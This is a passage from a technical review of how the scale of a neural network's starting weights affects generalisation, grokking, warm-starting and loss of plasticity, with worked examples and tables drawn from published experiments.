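Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a network simple enough to solve exactly, which allows a cleaner comparison. This "diagonal" linear network multiplies each input $x_i$ by a coefficient $b_i = p_i^2 - q_i^2$ and adds up the results. It can represent the same functions as linear regression, but gradient descent acts on $p_i$ and $q_i$ instead of on $b_i$.

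Suppose the only training example has inputs 2 and 1 and a target of 2. The network fits it perfectly whenever

$$2b_1 + b_2 = 2,$$

so there are infinitely many solutions. If all four weights start at $\alpha$, gradient descent with very small steps reaches these:

| Starting weight $\alpha$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
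| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.005 |

Large starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, $(0.8, 0.4)$. With smaller starting weights, the solution approaches $(1, 0)$, which has the smallest sum of absolute values and does not use the second input.

The difference comes from compound growth. Each step changes a weight in proportion to its current size and its input, so $p_1$ grows at twice the percentage rate of $p_2$. When the weights start at 0.1, they have to grow a lot, and $p_1$ ends at 0.98 but $p_2$ at only 0.31. Squaring widens the gap to about 0.95 against 0.10. When they start at 10, both grow by a fraction of a percent, so the growth barely compounds and the coefficients stay in the 2:1 ratio of the inputs.

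Woodworth and colleagues proved a general version for any number of inputs and examples. If training reaches a perfect fit, then among all perfect fits it has found the one that minimises

$$Q_\alpha(b) = \alpha^2\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{b_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\!\left(\frac{z}{2}\right).$$

When $\alpha$ is large, every $z$ is small and $q(z)$ is close to $z^2/4$, so $Q_\alpha$ behaves like the sum of squares. When $\alpha$ is tiny, $q(z)$ grows almost in proportion to $|z|$, so $Q_\alpha$ behaves like the sum of absolute values. This penalty describes a preference that comes from the starting weights and the way gradient descent changes them, not from a term added to the loss. It is a worked-out case of the regularisation through initialisation that Erhan and colleagues had proposed for pretraining.

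The relative sizes of the starting weights also matter, but only when the weights start large. If the weights for the second input start at twice the size of the others, the solution reached from a large start changes from $(0.8, 0.4)$ to $(0.5, 1.0)$. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, the solution still approaches $(1, 0)$.

### When each answer generalises better

The training example does not determine which solution is right. On a new example with inputs 0 and 1, the large-start network predicts 0.4 and the small-start network predicts almost 0. The small-start network's prediction is right if the target depends only on the first input, while the large-start network's is right if the true coefficients are 0.8 and 0.4.

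Small starting weights have a big advantage when only a few of many inputs matter. With $d$ inputs of which $r$ are relevant, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $r \log d$ for the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, and as $d$ for the one with the smallest sum of squares. For 5 relevant inputs out of 10,000, that is about 46 examples versus 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

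A similar preference appears in a task with missing data. Woodworth and colleagues built 10-by-10 tables by multiplying a column of random numbers by a row, and trained a two-layer linear network on 60 of the 100 entries. With small starting weights, training found tables with about as simple a structure as the true one. With large starting weights, it fitted the 60 known entries and left the others almost unchanged. The change between these outcomes depended on the width $k$ as well as the size of the weights, and happened where $\alpha^2 k$ was about 1.

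However, training can be slow at first if the weights start very close to zero, which is a saddle point of these networks. In the two-layer diagonal network, $\alpha$ may also have to be exponentially small to get close to the smallest sum of absolute values, though deeper versions don't need such a small $\alpha$. Woodworth and colleagues therefore suggested using the largest starting weights with which the network still generalises well.

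Standard practice may already be near that point. They trained a network with 5,000 rectifier units on MNIST, multiplying the weights from He's rule by a constant and choosing the best learning rate for each multiplier. Every network classified all its training images correctly. Test error was about 1.4% for multipliers up to 2 and about 2.4% for multipliers of 50 or more, close to the 2.7% they got by training only the output layer on random features. In all their experiments with nonlinear networks, unmodified He initialisation generalised well and was just outside the lazy regime. Large starting weights therefore led to worse solutions on a real dataset, but at multipliers well outside the normal range.

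### Memorising the training set

With an unusual activation function, large starting weights can stop a network from generalising at all. In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) trained two-layer networks whose hidden units output the sine of their total input. When they increased only the size of the first layer's starting weights, accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images fell to chance, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The same happened on two other image datasets and in a four-layer network.

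The sine function explains why the failure is so complete. For a close relative of this network, in which each unit also has a random bias, the expected similarity between the hidden outputs for two images $x$ and $x'$ is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\lVert x - x'\rVert^2\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the first-layer weights. For two images a distance of 2 apart, this factor is 0.98 if $\sigma = 0.1$, but 0.14 if $\sigma = 1$ and practically zero if $\sigma = 3$. With large weights every image therefore gets its own unrelated set of features. A training step that corrects the answer for one cat does nothing for any other cat, so the network can learn each training image separately and know nothing about the test images.

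Large weights also produce gradients that are small compared with the weights, so a badly chosen learning rate might have caused the memorisation. Mehta and colleagues checked this by varying the first layer's learning rate with $\sigma$ fixed at 1, which is about 45 times the value Glorot's rule gives for that layer. The network memorised at a wide range of learning rates, and at higher ones it failed to fit even the training images.

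Rectifier networks also generalised worse when their starting weights were large, but they stayed well above chance. Enlarging the weights into a rectifier only enlarges its output, so the features for different images do not become unrelated in the same way. Mehta and colleagues traced the remaining effect to the loss function. When the outputs are large, the softmax function, which turns them into class probabilities, gives nearly all the probability to one class at the start of training. Images of the same class then get different error signals, depending on which class the random network assigns them to. If the outputs start near zero, all images of a class get nearly the same error signal and push the weights in a common direction.

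Mehta and colleagues reached these bad global minima by changing only the scale of one layer's starting weights. But sine units and such large weights are both rare, and shrinking the weights below a certain size did not improve generalisation further.

### Generalising long after fitting

A network that has memorised its training data may still generalise later, a phenomenon called grokking. In 2022, Power and colleagues described it in small networks trained on arithmetic tasks such as addition modulo a prime number. The networks fitted the training examples quickly, did badly on the test examples for a long time, and then improved on them abruptly.

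Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained the delay by the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. They argued that solutions that generalise are concentrated around a certain norm $w_c$, while solutions that merely fit the training data are plentiful at larger norms. A network with a large starting norm $w_0$ quickly finds one of the nearby memorising solutions. Once the training loss is almost zero, only weight decay still moves the weights. If its strength is $\lambda$, the norm shrinks as $w_0 e^{-\lambda t}$, and it reaches $w_c$ after a time

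$$t = \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\lambda}.$$

Weight decay that is ten times weaker should therefore make the delay ten times longer.

Experiments with a student network learning to imitate a teacher matched this formula. When Liu and colleagues doubled the student's starting weights, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the weight decay, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on it. Without weight decay, the student did not generalise within 100,000 steps. When they halved the starting weights, it generalised quickly at every setting.

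Combining a small training set with enlarged starting weights also produced grokking on ordinary data. On 1,000 MNIST digits, test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training images. On 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the normal size, the network fitted the data within about 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000. The comparison run with normal weights had no weight decay, so the starting size was not the only difference. On 200 molecules, tripling the starting weights delayed generalisation. Neither of the molecule runs used weight decay, so something else must have moved the network towards a better solution.

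### Is the weight norm really the cause?

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in which a network trained on modular arithmetic grokked without weight decay while its weight norm increased. They argued that large starting weights cause grokking only because they make training lazy. The network first fits the data as well as it can with its initial features, and generalises once those features have slowly changed.

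If this explanation is right, laziness from any other source should also delay generalisation. Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant without changing the starting weights. Larger constants lengthened the delay, and small ones removed it. In a one-layer transformer known to grok on modular addition, changing this constant alone could make the delay disappear.

The amount of data also matters in this account. For one of their tasks, learning a quadratic function of $D$ inputs, a lazy network needs a number of examples that grows as $D^2$, but a network that learns features can learn from a number proportional to $D$. Grokking can occur between those two amounts, where the lazy fit generalises badly but the data are enough to learn a better solution. With far more data, the network can fit the training set only by generalising. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*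 (2025) derives the same two phases mathematically, a fast approach to the lazy solution followed by a slow drift among solutions that fit equally well. *Position* (2025) concludes that grokking is a symptom of poor initialisation, which smaller starting weights can fix.

Other researchers kept finding a link with the norm. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five networks of the same width all grokked at a similar norm, although some took much longer to reach it. A network may have to reach that norm before it can generalise, or the norm may just usually be near that value when generalisation begins.

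To separate these possibilities, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained networks on modular addition and rescaled the weights after every training step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The networks grokked at every norm tested near the usual one, so no single value was necessary. But the delay before grokking grew exponentially with the norm, and roughly doubled when the norm was held 10% higher. Rescaling the weights only once, after the network had memorised the data, changed the delay by no more than about 15%, because training brought the norm back to its usual path.

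The weight norm may matter mostly because it affects the size of the output. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) held the norm fixed while varying the output scale. With the usual classification loss, most of the delay came from the output scale. This result agrees well with Kumar and colleagues' experiments, and it would explain how grokking can occur while the norm is rising. It also fits Truong and colleagues' finding that normalisation layers alter the effect, since these layers partly disconnect the size of the weights from the size of the output.

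The lazy-to-rich account therefore explains more of the evidence than a critical norm does, at least for these small networks. In both accounts, large starting weights first lead to a solution that generalises poorly, and the rest of the training procedure determines how long the network keeps that solution.

### Much smaller weights in language models

As described earlier, Hang and colleagues found that much smaller starting weights can improve language models. They drew the weights of each matrix with standard deviation

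$$\sigma = d^{-\gamma},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. The usual scale corresponds to $\gamma = 0.5$, and even DeepSeek-V3's small weights correspond to only about 0.58. At a width of 2,048, moving from $\gamma = 0.5$ to $\gamma = 1$ reduces the standard deviation from 0.022 to 0.0005.

The benefit faded in larger models until Hang and colleagues reduced the constant $\epsilon$ in RMSNorm and dealt with a second obstacle, the "attention sink", in which attention heads put much of their attention on the first token regardless of what that token is. Small starting weights raised the average share of attention on the first token by about 0.11 in the model with 1.5 billion weights.

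They addressed the sink with gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its current input. When a head has nothing useful to add, this number can be close to 0, so the head doesn't need to attend to the first token instead. With the reduced $\epsilon$ already in place, gating lowered the loss by about 0.047 at $\gamma = 1$ and by 0.004 at $\gamma = 0.5$.

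Hang and colleagues estimated that, with both obstacles removed, small starting weights helped as much as making the model about 79% larger. They also saw the benefit weaken with size and recover after the same changes in two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The larger had 3.2 billion weights in total.

### Why smaller is not always better

To explain why the loss rose again beyond $\gamma = 1$, Hang and colleagues compared the residual branches' contributions to the stream with the token embeddings it starts from.

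Each embedding entry has a typical size of $d^{-\gamma}$. RMSNorm rescales the entries to about 1 before they enter a branch. Multiplying by a random matrix then adds up $d$ terms of size $d^{-\gamma}$ with mixed signs, which gives a result of about $\sqrt{d}\,d^{-\gamma} = d^{1/2-\gamma}$. After a second matrix, the size is about $d^{1-2\gamma}$. The ratio of the branch output to the embedding is therefore

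$$\frac{d^{1-2\gamma}}{d^{-\gamma}} = d^{1-\gamma}.$$

At a width of 2,048, this ratio is about 45 for $\gamma = 0.5$, exactly 1 for $\gamma = 1$, where the two contributions are balanced, and about 0.2 for $\gamma = 1.2$. Above $\gamma = 1$, the untrained network mostly passes its input along. The ratios Hang and colleagues measured followed the formula.

The balance point of $\gamma = 1$ depends on shrinking the embeddings by the same rule. If their entries had a size of 1 instead, the same calculation would put the balance at $\gamma = 0.5$. Weak branches may not fully explain why very small weights do harm. As described earlier, models that start with zeros in the last weights of each branch can train very well, although their branches contribute nothing at first. The other weights in those models keep a normal size, whereas a high $\gamma$ shrinks all the weights together.

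### Simple structure first

Hang and colleagues also tracked the stable rank of the weight matrices during training. The stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. It is 4 if four singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and close to 1 if one is much larger than the rest. With $\gamma = 1$, the stable rank dropped steeply at first as the rows of a matrix lined up along a few shared directions. It then climbed as the rows spread out. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it started high and declined slowly.

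*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) describes a similar pattern in smaller networks. A network with tiny starting weights moves from one saddle point to the next, bringing a few more units into use each time. The loss stays level near each saddle and drops between them. The network therefore learns simple solutions before complicated ones, much as the diagonal network relied on one input before the other had grown. Kumar and Haupt caution that the theory is incomplete and mostly covers linear or shallow networks, so applying it to language models relies on their resemblance to these networks.

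### Reasoning or memorising?

From this gradual growth in complexity, Hang and colleagues argue that small starting weights favour genuine reasoning over memorisation, and they report the largest gains on tasks that demand reasoning. Their results for the model with 1.5 billion weights allow a rough check:

| Benchmark | Mainly tests | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 1$ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | science questions | 27.28 | 29.01 | 1.73 |
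| TriviaQA | recall of facts | 8.80 | 13.00 | 4.20 |
| MMLU | exam questions | 25.32 | 27.11 | 1.79 |
| HellaSwag | choosing a likely continuation | 38.74 | 43.38 | 4.64 |
| BBH | varied reasoning tasks | 28.18 | 29.50 | 1.32 |
| SocialIQA | social situations | 40.17 | 40.22 | 0.05 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 2.70 | 7.60 | 4.90 |
| MATH500 | competition mathematics | 6.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 |

Hang and colleagues report averages of 22.47 and 24.98, but the eight scores in the first column average 22.15, so the gain was 2.8 points instead of 2.5.

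The mathematics results support the claim, with an average gain of 4.5 points, but the other results do not. Scores on TriviaQA, the purest test of remembered facts, rose by 4.2 points, over three times as much as on BBH, which was designed to test reasoning. Scores rose by an average of 2.6 points on the three benchmarks that Hang and colleagues class as knowledge, and by 2.0 on the three they class as commonsense reasoning. These results look more like a general improvement than a trade of memory for reasoning. The mathematics scores are also very low, and the gain on MATH500 amounts to 20 more correct answers out of 500.

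Hang and colleagues also offer evidence from individual tokens, where the improvement was concentrated on fairly difficult tokens and was smaller on the easiest and the very hardest. In one example about a quadratic function, the model improved at the steps that follow from earlier ones. But a token can be difficult because it requires either a rare fact or an inference, and its difficulty doesn't show which. A better test would use questions on which a memorised shortcut and the correct rule give different answers, as in the question-forming task that Zhao and colleagues used to compare seeds.

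The size of the overall gain is uncertain too. Hang and colleagues list one peak learning rate for each model size and report no repeated runs with different seeds. The best learning rate may well depend on the size of the starting weights, so tuning it separately for each initialisation could shrink or widen the gain. They also trained all the dense models on the same 36 billion tokens, which is only 24 tokens per weight for the largest, and longer training might change the comparison.

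Independent results on related questions are mixed. Stern and colleagues also found that changing the starting scale can improve a language model, but their best random start at a billion tokens kept the larger embeddings. This does not support shrinking every matrix by the same rule.

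## When a bad start survives training and when it is erased

Starting from deliberately bad weights is the hardest test of whether training erases the effects of initialisation. If ordinary training recovers from such a start, the choice between two sensible starts probably matters much less. Training has recovered in some of these experiments and not in others, depending mostly on the learning rate, the regularisation and the noise in training.

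### Starting from memorised nonsense

Liu and colleagues deliberately produced bad global minima by changing only the initial weights. They copied every training image several times, blanked out random pixels in each copy and gave each copy a random label. They trained a network until it had memorised these labels, then used its weights as the starting point for training on the original images with the correct labels. Constructing this initialisation does not require knowing the correct labels.

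They compared this bad start with an ordinary random one under eight versions of stochastic gradient descent. These were the test accuracies of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five seeds:

| Added to plain gradient descent | Random start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% |
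| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in all sixteen cases. With plain gradient descent, the bad start lowered test accuracy by almost 29 points. Any one addition removed most of that drop, and any two reduced it to less than a point.

How far the weights moved helps to explain this. Liu and colleagues divided the distance between the starting and final weights by the size of the final weights. With plain gradient descent, this ratio was 0.95 from a random start but only 0.21 from the bad one. A network that has memorised random labels can apparently fit the correct ones with small adjustments, after which training barely changes the weights.

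With all three additions, the distance from the bad start, divided by the norm of the final weights, was 12.4. This ratio can be large without the weights having moved far, because the final weights had become small. By the triangle inequality, the norm of the starting weights was between 11.4 and 13.4 times that of the final ones. Much of the movement was therefore shrinkage, which is the expected effect of weight decay.

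Liu and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation contributes more to good generalisation than researchers had thought. The result for momentum complicates this conclusion, because momentum almost closed the gap by itself without penalising any solution. With the usual coefficient of 0.9, momentum can make steps up to ten times as large, so larger steps may be enough to leave a bad region. Liu and colleagues used standard learning rates and acknowledged that unusually large ones might also let plain gradient descent recover from a bad start.

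### Why a perfect fit can trap a network

The two-weight network with loss $(ab-1)^2$ shows how a start can persist. It fits perfectly wherever $ab = 1$, which includes both $(1, 1)$ and $(0.17, 5.92)$. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, used it to study what gradient descent preserves. They defined the imbalance $D = a^2 - b^2$. If $g = 2(ab - 1)$, one step of gradient descent gives

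$$a_{\text{new}} = a - \eta g b, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = b - \eta g a,$$

and multiplying out gives

$$D_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta^2 g^2)\,D .$$

With a tiny learning rate $\eta$, the term $\eta^2 g^2$ is negligible and $D$ hardly changes. A network that starts at $(1, 6)$ has $D = -35$ and ends near $(0.17, 5.92)$, where $D$ is still $-35$. Larger steps reduce the imbalance, but only until the network stops making errors at $ab = 1$, where $g$ is zero.

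One remedy is to keep the errors from disappearing. If the target at each step is 0 or 2 at random instead of 1, the average target is unchanged, but $g$ can no longer settle at zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, the imbalance halves within about 1,700 steps. Das and colleagues trained the network on targets that cycled through 0, 1 and 2, and it ended near the balanced solution.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, proved a general version. If training adds fresh random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels at every step, the weights approximately follow gradient descent on

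$$L(w) + \lambda R(w), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{b},$$

where $b$ is the batch size. For small learning rates, $R$ is about a quarter of the sum of all the curvatures of the loss. The noise keeps jolting the weights, and a jolt of a given size raises the loss more in a narrow valley than in a wide one, so on average the weights drift towards flatter ground. In the two-weight network, the curvatures add up to 4 at $(1, 1)$ and to about 70 at $(0.17, 5.92)$.

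The theorem applies even if training starts at a perfect fit, where ordinary mini-batch noise vanishes because every example has zero gradient. It guarantees that training comes close to a stationary point of the combined loss, but not that this point generalises well. It also assumes a smooth network, which excludes rectifiers because they have a kink at zero.

Label noise can undo a bad start, even without augmentation or weight decay. Damian and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18. They used Liu and colleagues' method to create a start with 100% training accuracy and 48% test accuracy, then continued training while flipping each label with probability 0.2. In the median of three runs, test accuracy rose to within one percentage point of what ordinary training reaches from a random start, and the sum of the curvatures fell as accuracy improved.

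### Warm starts

Training first on correct labels can also give a network a bad start. Companies that receive new data every day would like to continue training yesterday's network instead of beginning again, which is called warm-starting. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on half of the CIFAR-10 training images until it converged, then on all of them. Its accuracy on held-out images was 51.7% with stochastic gradient descent, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on all the images from a random start. With Adam, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. Training accuracy was as high as from a random start, so the warm start worsened generalisation.

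With Adam, the damage was larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than on CIFAR-10. It was 6.4 points on CIFAR-100 but only 0.1 points on photographs of house numbers. With stochastic gradient descent, the damage was smaller on both of these datasets than on CIFAR-10. Logistic regression suffered less than a point of damage on every dataset. Its loss function has no separate valleys, so the starting point should not affect where training eventually ends. A few passes through the first half of CIFAR-10 were enough to do some harm to ResNet-18.

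These results are consistent with the benefits of pretraining. Pretraining usually uses data that the later task lacks, whereas the first stage of a warm start uses only part of the data available in the second, so it adds no information and can only save time or do harm.

Ash and Adams tried penalties on the weights and two other kinds of regularisation. All three improved the warm-started networks, but randomly initialised networks with the same regularisation still did better. This seems to differ from what Liu and colleagues found, and the learning rate is a likely reason. Ash and Adams used 0.001 in these tests, while Liu and colleagues began at 0.1.

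In a wider search, Ash and Adams found learning rates and batch sizes that let warm-started networks generalise as well as randomly initialised ones. But those networks took about as long to train as they would have from a random start. Their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so training had removed the harm by erasing the warm start.

Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, keeps part of the start. Before each new round of training, it changes every weight to

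$$w_{\text{new}} = \lambda w_{\text{old}} + p ,$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1 and $p$ is a little random noise. In a rectifier network without biases or normalisation, shrinking all the weights preserves which class gets the highest score but makes the network less confident. Familiar images then produce gradients again. Without this step, new images produce much larger gradients than familiar ones, so they dominate the updates. Shrink and perturb closed the gap in several settings, and the networks still fitted the data faster than from a random start. More shrinkage generally improved accuracy but lengthened training.

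### Loss of plasticity

Warm-starting is one case of loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data after earlier training. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) distinguishes networks that can no longer fit the new data from those that fit them but generalise worse than a freshly initialised network would. The first problem corresponds to high-loss minima and the second to bad global minima, but here the harmful start comes from earlier training. The study also found that loss of plasticity is less severe when tasks change gradually than when they change abruptly, as they do in most experiments.

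No single cause explains every case. *FIRE* (2026) lists several warning signs, including units that stop responding, weights that keep growing and features that become too similar. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) notes that the same difficulty can arise when developers fine-tune a pretrained network on a different kind of data.

In a network with normalisation layers, larger weights make each training step relatively smaller. The effective learning rate is roughly $\eta/\lVert w\rVert^2$ for gradient descent and $\eta/\lVert w\rVert$ for Adam, so weights that grew during the first task slow down learning on the second.

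Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, tested whether restoring the effective learning rate would help. They held the weights at their initial size and raised the learning rate again when new data arrived. Image classifiers trained first on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10, and then on all of it, reached the same final accuracy. Raising the learning rate without controlling the weights worked less well. They argue that grokking has the same explanation, because in both cases a network must replace features that fit its training data but generalise badly, and needs large enough steps to do so. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the higher rates helped in some video games but made training unstable in others.

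*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) found that restarting the learning-rate schedule almost closed the warm-start gap. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) compared other remedies and found that weight penalties worked well in most small networks but did not help the larger VGG-16, while shrink and perturb worked well in VGG-16 but only slightly in the small ones.

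### Measuring what remains of the start

A bad start made from memorised labels or old data differs from a random one in many ways at once. Das and colleagues changed only the size of the random weights and measured how much of the effect remained after training. They define initialisation memory as

$$M = \max_{\sigma} \bar A(\sigma) - \min_{\sigma} \bar A(\sigma),$$

where $\bar A(\sigma)$ is the average test accuracy over seeds at starting scale $\sigma$. A value of zero means that test accuracy does not depend on the scale, but the networks could still differ in other ways.

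They trained a nine-layer ResNet with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, drawing each layer's weights with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}$. The scale $\sigma$ ranged from 0.1 to 2.5, and He initialisation corresponds to about 1.4. Combining 25 scales, five optimisers, five batch sizes and ten seeds gave 6,250 networks. All began with a learning rate of 0.001, which is low for stochastic gradient descent.

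At a batch size of 128, plain gradient descent reached an average training accuracy of at least 99.5% at every scale. However, its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a difference of 26.5 points before rounding. The difference was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon. Adam used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain its advantage.

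Starting at the largest scale, which made the shallow network generalise poorly, led to a poor fit in the 56-layer network. With plain gradient descent, the deeper network fitted only 60.7% of the training images, although early stopping may have cut some runs short.

Batch normalisation makes the output of most layers insensitive to the size of their weights, so starting with larger weights changes the effective learning rate more than the initial function. When the weights are 25 times as large, the first steps of plain gradient descent are about 625 times smaller relative to the weights. Part of the 26.5 points may therefore come from training with larger steps, and Das and colleagues' experiment cannot separate this effect from the influence of the initial function.

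After 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300, the difference was still about 26 points, though this was a single seed. A standard, well-tuned recipe with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and augmentation removed the difference, giving 94.2% test accuracy at both ends of the range of scales. Das and colleagues did not test the scales in between with this recipe, but a large difference there seems unlikely. They concluded that starting weights are mainly useful for making training possible and stable, and that a scheme designed to improve the final network has little lasting benefit under such a recipe.

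### Three time scales of forgetting

Das and colleagues explain these results by counting the effects that erase the start, instead of the passes through the data. For training with $K$ steps, learning rates $\eta_k$, batch size $b$ and weight decay $\lambda$, they propose three totals:

$$T_{\text{SGD}} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{k<K}\eta_k^2, \qquad T_{L_2} = \lambda\sum_{k<K}\eta_k, \qquad T_{\text{adapt}} = \sum_{k<K}\eta_k .$$

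$T_{\text{SGD}}$ measures the effect of mini-batch noise. In the two-weight network, each step shrinks the imbalance by a fraction $\eta^2 g^2$, and the part of $g^2$ that comes from noise is proportional to $1/b$. Summing this over all steps gives the formula. Because the learning rate is squared, multiplying it by ten has the same effect as taking a hundred times as many steps.

$T_{L_2}$ measures the total effect of weight decay, which shrinks both weights directly. The imbalance is proportional to $e^{-2T_{L_2}}$, so about 14% of it remains when $T_{L_2} = 1$ and almost none when $T_{L_2} = 5$.

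$T_{\text{adapt}}$ applies to Adam and similar optimisers. In plain gradient descent, the main changes in $a^2$ and $b^2$ are both $-2\eta g a b$, so they cancel in $a^2 - b^2$ and leave only a tiny term in $\eta^2$. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so the changes no longer cancel and the imbalance can move in proportion to $\eta$. It need not move towards zero, and it stops changing if the gradient vanishes. In one run without mini-batch noise, Adam moved $D$ only from $-35$ to about $-27$.

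The table below applies the first formula to Das and colleagues' runs with neither weight decay nor momentum. The totals treat the learning rate as constant, although it fell during the 300-pass runs:

| Learning rate | Batch size | Passes through the data | $T_{\text{SGD}}$ | Difference in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 128 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 points |
| 0.001 | 128 | 5,000 | 0.01 | about 26 points |
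| 0.001 | 16 | 300 | 0.05 | 22.8 points |
| 0.01 | 128 | 300 | 0.07 | 23.8 points |
| 0.001 | 16 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 21.9 points |
| 0.01 | 16 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 points |
| 0.1 | 128 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 points |
| 0.1 | 16 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 points |

The difference falls almost steadily as the total rises, while the number of passes predicts it poorly. Weight decay follows the same pattern. At a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, raising $T_{L_2}$ from 0.94 to 4.7 cut the difference from 17.4 points to 0.9.

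The totals are less reliable for other kinds of bad start. For Liu and colleagues' networks with weight decay alone, $T_{L_2}$ was about 3 and the gap between the two starts fell from 29 points to 4, which fits the total well. But with plain gradient descent, $T_{\text{SGD}}$ was about 4.6 and the effect of the bad start remained almost unchanged. This is probably because $T_{\text{SGD}}$ counts every step equally, whereas mini-batch noise fades once the network fits its data. A network that begins by memorising reaches that point after changing only slightly.

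Das and colleagues describe the formulas as organising principles, not as a theorem about real networks. They derived the formulas for linear networks and tested them on one family of image classifiers, but not on language models.

### Why the effect might last in language models

Language models usually train with AdamW or a similar optimiser, so Das and colleagues' results suggest that the starting scale should hardly matter by the end of training. Yet Hang and colleagues found that much smaller starting weights lowered the final loss and raised benchmark scores, at least after two changes to the architecture. No experiment has yet shown which of several possible explanations is right.

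In Das and colleagues' units, Hang and colleagues compared a scale of 1 with about 0.02 for a model of width 2,048, while the smallest scale in the image experiments was 0.1. With Adam and a batch size of 128, average accuracy was 87.6% at a scale of 1 and 86.9% at 0.1, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. Most of Adam's remaining dependence on initialisation came from unusually large weights. The image experiments therefore give no evidence that shrinking the initial weights helps, but they did not test scales as small as Hang and colleagues did.

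Training length is another possible explanation. The classifiers saw every image hundreds of times and had time to keep changing after they fit the data. Language models usually see most of their text only once and are still improving when training ends. Small starting weights may simply speed up learning, in which case a longer run would narrow the gap. The forgetting formulas make this conjecture plausible. Suppose a model trains on 36 billion tokens, as Hang and colleagues' did, with illustrative values of a million tokens per step, a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1. $T_{L_2}$ is then about 1, a level at which the image classifiers still depended strongly on their start. $T_{\text{adapt}}$ is about 11, compared with 94 for Adam in the image experiments. The thresholds may be quite different for transformers, so these estimates are only a reason to test longer runs.

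A single pass over a huge supply of fresh text could instead make the starting weights matter less. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) found that models with large starting weights tended to memorise small datasets but moved towards general rules when there was too much data to memorise. However, models with small starting weights and strong weight decay did better at every amount of data tested.

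That comparison changed the starting weights and the weight decay together, as did *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025), which reported gains across model and data sizes. Weight decay is one of the things that erase the influence of the starting weights, so we can't tell from these gains how much of that influence survived training. Varying the two separately would be more informative.

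The architecture may matter as well. In a transformer, the starting scale affects how strongly each branch contributes to the residual stream, how sharply attention focuses and how large the token embeddings are. Normalisation does not cancel all of these effects. *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (2025) traces the influence of small starting weights to the embeddings, which come to reflect the labels that each token predicts. Embeddings might also retain the effects of initialisation for longer than other weights, since a rare token's input embedding gets few updates, but this is speculation. Hang and colleagues' results support a role for the architecture. The benefit almost disappeared in their largest standard model, much as Das and colleagues would predict, and returned only with the two changes.

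Finally, the studies measured different things. Test accuracy changes only when a classifier's top answer changes, while a language model's loss responds to every small shift in probability. The well-tuned image classifiers had the same accuracy from both starting scales but could still have differed slightly in loss. A lower loss does not prove that a language model has reached a different kind of solution, because the model with the higher loss might match it after a little more training.
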